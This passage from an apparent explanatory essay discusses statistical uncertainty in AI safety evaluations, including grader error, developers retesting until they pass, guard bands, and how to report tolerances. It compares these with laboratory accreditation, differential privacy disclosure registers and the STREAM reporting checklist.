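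Repeated answers to the same prompt also form a cluster. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) separates prediction noise, which arises because a model can answer the same question differently each time, from data noise, which arises because the test includes only some of the possible questions. Running the 1,000 prompts ten times reduces the prediction noise but not the data noise, so an error bar based only on repeated runs leaves out part of the uncertainty. OpenAI acknowledges in its system cards that its method, which resamples attempts at each problem, "can lead to overly tight confidence intervals".

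Wang also found that many leading evaluations have too little statistical power to detect modest differences between models. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two models typically have to differ by 11 percentage points for the difference to be significant in an ordinary comparison. If evaluators compare the models question by question and average repeated answers, 2 to 4 points are enough. This method would help test a rule that a new model must not be more harmful than the previous one, since testers can give both models the same prompts, but it doesn't help with a fixed limit of 1%.

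### When graders make mistakes

If an AI grader misses half of all harmful answers and raises no false alarms, a chatbot with a true harmful-answer rate of 1% appears to have a rate of 0.5%, and its chance of passing the guarded test rises from 3% to 44%. False alarms put the developer at a disadvantage because they raise the apparent rate and make the chatbot less likely to pass.

Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, correct for both errors by moving the limit. If the grader flags a share t of harmful answers and a share f of harmless ones, a chatbot exactly at the limit p gets flags at the rate

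p′ = f + (t − f)p.

Suppose the grader catches 90% of harmful answers and wrongly flags 2% of harmless ones. The 1% limit on harmful answers then becomes a 2.88% limit on flagged answers. A chatbot that never gives a harmful answer would have 2% of its answers flagged, which is only 0.88 percentage points below the limit.

Testers also have to estimate t and f from answers that people have labelled, and the uncertainty in those estimates widens the guard band. Suppose people label 1,000 harmless and 100 harmful answers, and the AI grader then judges 100,000 more. Feng and colleagues' formula sets the acceptance limit at about 2.15% of answers flagged, so a chatbot would usually pass only if its true rate was below about 0.2%. If people had instead graded the 1,000 answers in the original test, chatbots with true rates up to about 0.47% would have passed at least half the time.

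So a mediocre AI grader can be worse than no grader when the limit is this low. Feng and colleagues work out how good the grader has to be before it helps. Their main example uses a limit of 25%, where a false-alarm rate of 2% matters much less.

The choice of grader also introduces error. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) had three AI models grade 141 answers to prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark. Differences between the graders accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the average score, while the wording of the prompt accounted for less than 0.5%. In Messing's safety and political-ideology tests, the usual standard errors were 53% to 70% too small because they ignored such differences.

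A larger test can make this problem worse. With one grader and more prompts, the error bar shrinks around that grader's opinion, which may be wrong. Messing ran a simulation with data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote on which of two models gave the better answer. With 2,000 comparisons, intervals that should have been right 95% of the time were right only 78% of the time. For the safety benchmark, Messing projected that using three graders and three prompt wordings would cut the standard error by 49%, at nine times the cost.

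### When a developer can retest

A chatbot with a true rate of 1.2% has a 35% chance of passing under simple acceptance. If the developer may repeat the test with fresh prompts and report only the best result, that chance rises to 72% with three attempts and 88% with five. Guarded acceptance is harder to pass by repeating the test, but a chatbot exactly at the limit still has a 54% chance of passing at least once in 27 attempts.

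Twenty-seven is a realistic number. In a case that Messing cites, that many private versions of Llama 4 competed on Chatbot Arena before launch, and only the top scorer's result became public. If the versions are equally good, the expected gain from choosing the best of K results is

E[max(Z₁, …, Z_K)] × σ,

where the Zs are independent draws from a standard normal distribution and σ is the standard deviation of the noise in the test. For K = 27, the first factor is about 2. A chatbot with a true rate of 1% has ten failures per test on average, with a standard deviation of about three, so its best result in 27 tests would typically be about four failures, just enough to pass.

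The union bound corrects for this too, if the developer fixes the number of attempts in advance. With four attempts, each gets an error probability of 1.25% instead of 5%, which lowers the number of failures allowed from four to three. A chatbot with a true rate of 0.5% then has a 71% chance of passing at least once. An honest developer with a good model is better off using the same 4,000 prompts in one large test, which could allow 29 failures and which the chatbot would pass 98% of the time.

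If the developer improves the chatbot after a failure, a new test is reasonable, but it should use new prompts, because the developer may have fixed only the answers that failed. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* describes a programme from July 2026 in which the US standards agency tests models on data that it keeps from developers. Secret prompts stop a model from learning the test, but a developer could still pass by luck if it had unlimited attempts.

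### Who should bear the doubt

Simple acceptance is also called "shared risk" because the producer and the user agree to share the consequences of wrong decisions. Greenwood, Bosnjakovic and colleagues (2021), in *GUM-LPU uncertainty evaluation*, call the name misleading because the risk is not always equal, even for a measurement exactly at the limit. A more basic objection for chatbots is that the people a harmful answer would hurt have usually not agreed to share the consequences.

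Feng and colleagues' procedure, like guarded acceptance, puts the burden of proof on the developer by presuming that a model is unsafe until the evidence shows otherwise. How many good models this holds back depends on how many are near the limit. Suppose a regulator tests 100 chatbots with 1,000 prompts each, and 90 have a true rate of 0.5% and ten have a true rate of 1.2%. On average, simple acceptance passes 89 of the good ones and between three and four of the bad ones. Guarded acceptance passes 40 good ones and almost no bad ones. Compared with simple acceptance, it prevents about 3.4 bad releases but holds back 49 more good chatbots, so it is worthwhile only if a bad release does at least about 15 times as much harm as holding back a good chatbot.

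That ratio looks steep, but the developer can change it by running a larger test. The best argument for guarded acceptance is that it gives the developer, who controls the size of the test, a reason to make it large. Guarded rejection gives the developer a reason to keep the test small. With 100 prompts, guarded rejection fails a chatbot only if it gets at least four wrong, so a chatbot with a true failure rate of 3% would pass 65% of the time. Under guarded acceptance, even a perfect score on 100 prompts would not be enough to pass.

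Guarded rejection makes more sense when failure leads to a punishment, as with speeding tickets. A regulator could reasonably require strong evidence of safety before allowing a release and strong evidence of a violation before imposing a fine. Under those rules, six failures in 1,000 would not justify either a release or a fine.

### No single true value

OIML limits its method to quantities with "an essentially unique true value". A steel rod has one length at a given temperature, but a chatbot's rate of harmful answers depends on which prompts people send, how much randomness the developer allows in its answers, and what counts as harm.

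NIST's February 2026 report, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, distinguishes two true values for a single test. Benchmark accuracy is how well a model does on the exact questions in the test, while generalized accuracy is how well it would do on all similar questions. If the chatbot always gives the same answer to the same prompt, its harm rate on these 1,000 prompts is exactly 0.6%, with no sampling uncertainty, so it meets the limit without needing a guard band. Its rate on all similar prompts could still be as high as 1.2%, so it fails under guarded acceptance. Both verdicts are correct, so the rule has to specify which rate it limits. For a chatbot that will face new prompts, the rate on all similar prompts is nearly always the relevant one.

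The definition of harm is harder to settle. In Messing's safety test, most disagreements between graders were about borderline cases, such as whether a refusal was adequate. These cases made up about 6% of the answers, six times the limit in the example, so a strict grader and a lenient one could reach opposite verdicts on the same answers without either making an obvious mistake. Averaging several graders gives a more stable number, but as Messing notes, it cannot establish which grader is right.

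UKAS partly addresses this problem for tests that rely on judgement, such as how much a textile has faded. It sees no sense in calculating an uncertainty for a result like "moderate". Instead, the laboratory controls the conditions it can measure, such as temperature and soaking time, and checks the examiner's reliability on reference samples. A chatbot tester could similarly fix the source of the prompts and the model's settings, then test the grader on answers whose labels experts agree on. But how reliable the grader must be depends on the limit. In one UKAS example, the examiner misclassifies fewer than 0.5% of samples. If a grader wrongly flagged 0.5% of harmless answers, a chatbot that never gave a harmful answer would fail the guarded test 56% of the time.

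## How to report a guarantee with a tolerance

Six harmful answers in 1,000 can mean either a pass or a fail under the same 1% limit, so readers learn very little from being told only that a chatbot "passed". The same is true of "certified" and "verified".

### What a full statement contains

To know what a developer has shown, a reader needs eight pieces of information:

1. **The system.** This means the exact version and whatever else affects its output, such as the number format and processor for a neural network, or the filters and sampling settings for a chatbot.
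2. **The cases.** A proof covers a set of inputs, while a statistical bound covers a distribution, so the developer has to describe where the test cases came from.
3. **The property.** The developer defines a failure and names the person or program that recognises one.
4. **Each slack.** Its size needs a unit and a direction, meaning whether it can cause false alarms or false assurance.
5. **The error probability α.** This goes with the number of attempts, because repeated tests give a bad system more chances to pass.
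6. **The assumptions.** Examples are that the verifier has no bugs and that the tests are independent.
7. **The choice of tolerance.** The developer states who chose it, when and why.
8. **The result at a stricter tolerance.** Stricter means a larger radius ε, or a smaller δ, p or α.

Numbers can be ambiguous even when they have units. UKAS gives the example of a scale that should weigh loads up to 4 kg "with an accuracy of 0.1 kg". The 0.1 kg could be the error, the smallest step on the display or the measurement uncertainty.

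Reporting the result at a stricter tolerance as well lets readers see whether the size of the slack matters. If the verdict stays the same, they don't need to argue about it. The 2026 competition for neural network verifiers provides similar information by putting borderline counterexamples in a separate class.

### "Certified robust" in full

Suppose a carmaker announces, "Our obstacle classifier is certified robust at 2/255, with a certified accuracy of 66%." The left column of this table gives a full version of that claim.

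| Full statement | What a reader can infer |
|---|---|
| We tested version 3.2, in single precision on the car's own processor. | The next update will need new certificates, and so will a copy that runs in half precision. |
| We used 10,000 photographs, drawn at random from those the car's camera took in daylight. | The result says nothing about driving at night. |
| For 6,600 photographs, we proved that the classifier gives the correct label throughout the ball. It mislabels 1,600 unaltered photographs, and we found counterexamples for 1,140 and no answer for 660. | Robust accuracy on these photographs is between 66% and 72.6%. For similar new photographs, about 65% to 67% should get a certificate. |
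| The ball lets every colour value of every pixel change by up to 2 of 255 brightness steps (ℓ∞ norm). | Thin fog is outside the ball, because it can change a black pixel by 10 steps. |
| The proofs include the processor's rounding error and allow no slack in the property. | A missing certificate may be a false alarm, but rounding cannot make a certificate false. |
| The proofs involve no random sampling. They assume a correct verifier, and a separate program checked each one. | α is zero. A bug could cause a false certificate only if the checker missed it too. |
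| Our safety team chose the radius before training, because camera noise never exceeded 1.8 steps in 2 million frames. | The radius covers a measured disturbance, and nobody chose it to suit the result. |
| At a radius of 4 steps, certified accuracy falls to 41%. | With a noisier camera, many of the certificates would be too weak. |

The certified accuracy is 66% in both versions, but only the full version lets a buyer judge whether the certificates suit a particular car. The reason for choosing the radius may be the hardest part to supply. A carmaker that took 2/255 from earlier papers should disclose that, so readers know the radius wasn't based on the camera.

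### "Passed the safety evaluation" in full

A chatbot company might announce: "Our chatbot passed its safety evaluation for questions about medicines." Here is a full version, also invented.

| Full statement | What a reader can infer |
|---|---|
| We tested version 4.1 with the filters and settings that users get. | A business that removes the filters needs a new test. |
| An outside assessor drew 1,000 prompts at random from August's questions about medicines, with at most one per user, and did not show them to us. | The company could not train on the prompts. The result covers ordinary users, not attackers who search for failures. |
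| An answer was harmful if at least two of three pharmacists thought that following it could injure someone. They disagreed about 2% of the answers. | The pharmacists disagreed about 20 answers, so stricter graders could have reached a different verdict. |
| Three answers were harmful. | The true rate could be as high as 0.77%, at 95% confidence. If users ask 2 million such questions a month, that would be about 15,000 harmful answers. |
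| The limit is a true rate of 1%. To show this with 95% confidence, we allow at most four harmful answers. | The rule has a guard band, so it errs towards failing good chatbots. |
| This was our only test of version 4.1. Version 4.0 failed in July with nine harmful answers. | If both versions were above the limit, the chance that at least one would pass was at most 10%. |
| Our safety board set the limit and the rule before the assessor drew the prompts. It chose 1% because our telephone advice line makes harmful mistakes at about that rate. | Nobody moved the mark to suit the score. Readers can dispute the comparison with the advice line. |
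| The chatbot would have failed with a limit of 0.5%, or if we had required 99% confidence. | The verdict depends on the chosen tolerance. |

The full statement makes the company look less impressive because it discloses the failed version and the stricter limits. But it also gives readers reasons to trust the verdict, such as the secret prompts and the rule fixed in advance.

### What accredited laboratories must state

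Testing laboratories already have to report in a similar way. ISO/IEC 17025, their international standard, requires a decision rule whenever a laboratory declares that an item conforms to a specification. The rule explains how the laboratory turns a measured value into a verdict and allows for uncertainty. In one UKAS example, a vehicle passes if its measured weight is below 2,200 kg and the uncertainty is at most 100 kg. UKAS calls a verdict that ignores uncertainty "worthless", because nobody has controlled the risk that it is wrong.

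Greenwood and colleagues worked out how much a reader can recover from different statements. In one example, the specification is a range from −2 to 2. If the laboratory reports only that the measured value was inside this range, the reader cannot calculate the uncertainty or the risk of a wrong verdict. Now suppose the laboratory adds that it accepts only values between −1.5 and 1.5, and that an accepted item conforms with a probability of at least 0.97. The reader can then reason as follows:

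1. The riskiest accepted value is 1.5 (or −1.5), which is 0.5 inside the limit.
2. If errors follow a normal distribution, a probability of 0.97 corresponds to a gap of 1.88 standard uncertainties.
3. The standard uncertainty is therefore 0.5/1.88, or about 0.27.

The reader can now use the item in further measurements and work out their uncertainty. If the laboratory left out the range from −2 to 2, the calculation would be impossible again, even with the other two numbers.

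If the customer has not asked for a verdict, a laboratory can also report just the result and let the customer decide whether it is good enough. An AI developer could do the same by publishing "three harmful answers in 1,000, upper bound 0.77%" and letting hospitals or regulators apply their own limits.

The requirement has not made every test clear. According to UKAS, many published test standards contain no decision rule, and many never mention measurement uncertainty, so the laboratory and the customer have to agree on the missing parts themselves. The requirement therefore mainly makes someone settle these questions before there is a verdict. Laboratories also have a reason to comply, because they need to meet the standard to be accredited, whereas AI developers still decide much of what they put in their public reports.

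### Disclosure in differential privacy

Differential privacy protects the people in a dataset by adding random noise to whatever an organisation publishes from it. It guarantees that including or leaving out one person's data changes the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^λ. The organisation chooses λ, the privacy-loss parameter, which the literature writes as ε. A smaller λ means more privacy but less accurate statistics. This limit is 2.7 when λ = 1, 148 when λ = 5, and more than 3 million when λ = 15, so two products can both offer "differential privacy" and give very different protection.

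Dwork, Kohli and Mulligan (2019), in *Differential Privacy in Practice*, interviewed people who had built such systems and found no agreement on how to choose λ. They proposed a public register in which organisations would disclose their values along with six other things:

- the ways in which information about a person can leak
- the unit of data that λ protects
- how fast the privacy loss builds up over time
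- the total loss allowed before the organisation stops using the data
- the variant of differential privacy
- the reasons for all these choices

The unit of data can matter as much as λ. In one of their examples, a film recommendation service might protect each viewing separately or a person's whole viewing history. If the service uses λ = 0.1 for each viewing and someone has watched 200 films, the guarantee for the whole history is only λ = 20, which is a factor of e^20, or almost 500 million. If a company published only "0.1" without naming the unit, the figure would be accurate but most readers would misunderstand it.

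*Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and Lefkovitz, 2025), published by the US standards agency NIST, explains how to judge claims of differential privacy. NIST's announcement gives the example of a software vendor who promises that nobody will be able to re-identify a person in the database. The guidelines do not settle how much privacy is enough. One of the NIST scientists involved said, "There is no simple answer for how to balance privacy with usefulness." Experts interviewed for *We Need a Standard* (2025) named nine categories of information that a privacy label should include, among them the unit of privacy, the usefulness of the data and an explanation of what the numbers mean.

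In most variants, λ depends on a second, very small slack η (δ in the literature), which is added to the bound on each probability. Suppose an organisation publishes one statistic with Gaussian noise whose standard deviation equals the most that one person can change the statistic. The same release has λ = 4.4 with η = 10⁻⁵ and λ = 6.5 with η = 10⁻¹⁰. *Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees via Operationally Equivalent ε* (2026) points out that organisations can therefore pick η to make λ look smaller. Kulynych, in *Goodbye (ε,δ), hello μ!*, notes that a system with λ = 6 can be less private than one with λ = 8.

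A single pair (λ, η) can be hard to interpret, as the 2020 US census shows. Its published guarantee has λ = 19.61 and η = 10⁻¹⁰, which on its own would allow a factor of about 330 million. But the pair is only one point on a curve, and the other points may be more reassuring. Publishing the whole curve would prevent anyone from reporting only a flattering point, but a curve is harder for readers to interpret and compare.

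### What the register has changed so far

Dwork and colleagues expected few companies to disclose their values voluntarily and argued for a law requiring disclosure. The register has instead grown through voluntary work. *A Community-Driven Differential Privacy Deployment Registry* (Altman, Ayalde and colleagues, 2025) reported more than 30 entries in a version hosted by OpenDP, a software project at Harvard. According to *Launching a Community-Driven Registry for DP Deployments* (2026), NIST planned to launch its own version around August 2026. Its editors would check entries for completeness but would not judge the quality of the protection.

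Published values already influence new systems. Altman and colleagues say that the few values available have become "de facto benchmarks" for engineers. *A list of real-world uses of differential privacy*, a blog post that Damien Desfontaines keeps up to date, ends with a separate list of projects that mention differential privacy but don't publish their parameters.

In *Practitioners' Perspectives on a Differential Privacy Deployment Registry*, Nanayakkara, Ghazi and Vadhan (2025) had 16 practitioners try a prototype registry with 21 entries. Most looked for similar projects when they had to design a new one, and one wanted to be among the 5% or 10% with the strongest protection. Two others worried that people would copy popular values even if these were poor choices. That happened with the radius of 8/255, which is a good argument for publishing the reasons along with the numbers.

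The study shows how practitioners expect to use a register, but not whether disclosure has improved privacy. Progress without a legal requirement has been slow since 2019, which supports one of the original predictions.

### Reporting standards for AI evaluations

The closest equivalent for AI evaluations is *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a checklist of 28 criteria written with advice from 23 experts. It covers question-and-answer tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. The criteria include the model version, the number of questions, the grading method, the uncertainty, the number of runs and a comparison with people.

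STREAM asks developers to report which scores would show that a capability is present or absent, why, and whether they chose these scores before or after the test. In an invented example, a developer registers a pass mark of 60% in advance because that is the average score of novices with a science degree. A lower score is strong evidence that the model lacks expert skill at solving laboratory problems, but a higher score is only weak evidence that it has the skill, so it leads to more tests.

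STREAM also asks for "falsification" conditions, the results that would have changed the developer's overall conclusion. It does not ask who chose the mark or what the verdict would be at a stricter one, though readers can often work out that verdict from the score.

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied the checklist to reports on three models from spring 2025: OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Of the 23 criteria they counted for the comparison, at least one report fully met eight and partly met another eight, while no report met the remaining seven. The missing items included example questions, full details of how the testers brought out the model's abilities, and falsification conditions.

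All three reports gave results for versions of the same virology test. Google DeepMind included confidence intervals but no scores from human experts, while OpenAI and Anthropic included human scores but no intervals. No report therefore gave readers enough information to judge whether the model was better than the experts. Reed and colleagues point out that some gaps would be easy to fill, because developers could copy details such as the number of questions from the paper that introduced the test.

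Other details can change the conclusion. OpenAI gave o3 a version of the virology test with one correct choice per question, and o3 scored 59%, the same as the earlier model o1. When the test's designers later used a harder version, in which a model must find all the correct choices, o3 scored 44% and o1 only 35%. OpenAI had disclosed the format, but readers could not have known that it was hiding an improvement. (The harder version came out after OpenAI's report.)

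The audit has limits. Its three authors also helped to write STREAM, and they chose companies that already published more than most. They sent their findings to the companies and considered any objections. The three reports came out before STREAM did, so the audit cannot show whether the standard has improved anything. STREAM also measures only the quality of reporting, so a developer could meet every criterion with a badly designed test, though outsiders would be able to see the flaws.

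### Misreading, gaming and secrecy

More detail can mislead people who don't know how to read it. The privacy register has three levels of disclosure, and Nanayakkara and colleagues told participants that a higher level did not mean better protection. Several still judged entries with less detail to be worse. One assumed that an organisation had made a poor choice wherever it left something out. Others feared that disclosing more would give critics and regulators material to use against them.

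Developers can reduce misreading by putting the limit, the result and the confidence in one sentence, with the full statement below it. Having all companies use the same reporting form also helps, because a company that admits a failed test looks bad mainly when its competitors can stay silent about theirs. This favors mandatory reporting over voluntary reporting.

A developer that tests its own model knows the mark anyway, so keeping it from the public does not address the more serious worry that companies will train their models to meet it. Training to the test requires knowing the questions, so the developer can publish the mark and one example while an outside assessor keeps the rest. Reed and colleagues consider publishing one example much less risky than publishing the whole test.

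Keeping the questions secret does not stop a developer from passing a test for dangerous capabilities through weak elicitation. Readers also need to know the tools, prompts and number of attempts the testers used. All three reports lacked this kind of detail.

Some of that information must stay secret because it could help someone build a weapon or get around a safeguard. STREAM lets developers leave it out if they give it to an independent party, such as a government AI security institute, and include that party's statement in the report. Developers can also black out the name of a pathogen in an example question and still show how hard the question is.

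This is a reasonable compromise, but readers have to trust the assessor. The developer may also redact what the assessor publishes, as Anthropic did with METR's review of its rate of progress. Assessors can therefore make their statements more useful by listing the subjects of the missing material and saying whether they would have reached the same verdict.

Developers may also object that they can't fix tolerances before testing because the science is changing too quickly. Reed and colleagues reply that a threshold announced in advance need not be binding. A developer can name the results that would indicate a substantially higher risk, then change its interpretation later and explain why. OpenAI already sets such thresholds internally. Anthropic publishes them for individual tests, although Reed and colleagues would like it to explain how it combines the results into an overall judgment.

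If even the mark is too sensitive to publish, then before testing begins the developer can deposit its test plan with the assessor and publish a cryptographic hash of the plan, a short code that would change if anyone altered the plan. Once the plan can be released, outsiders can check it against the hash and confirm that the developer did not change the mark after seeing the score.
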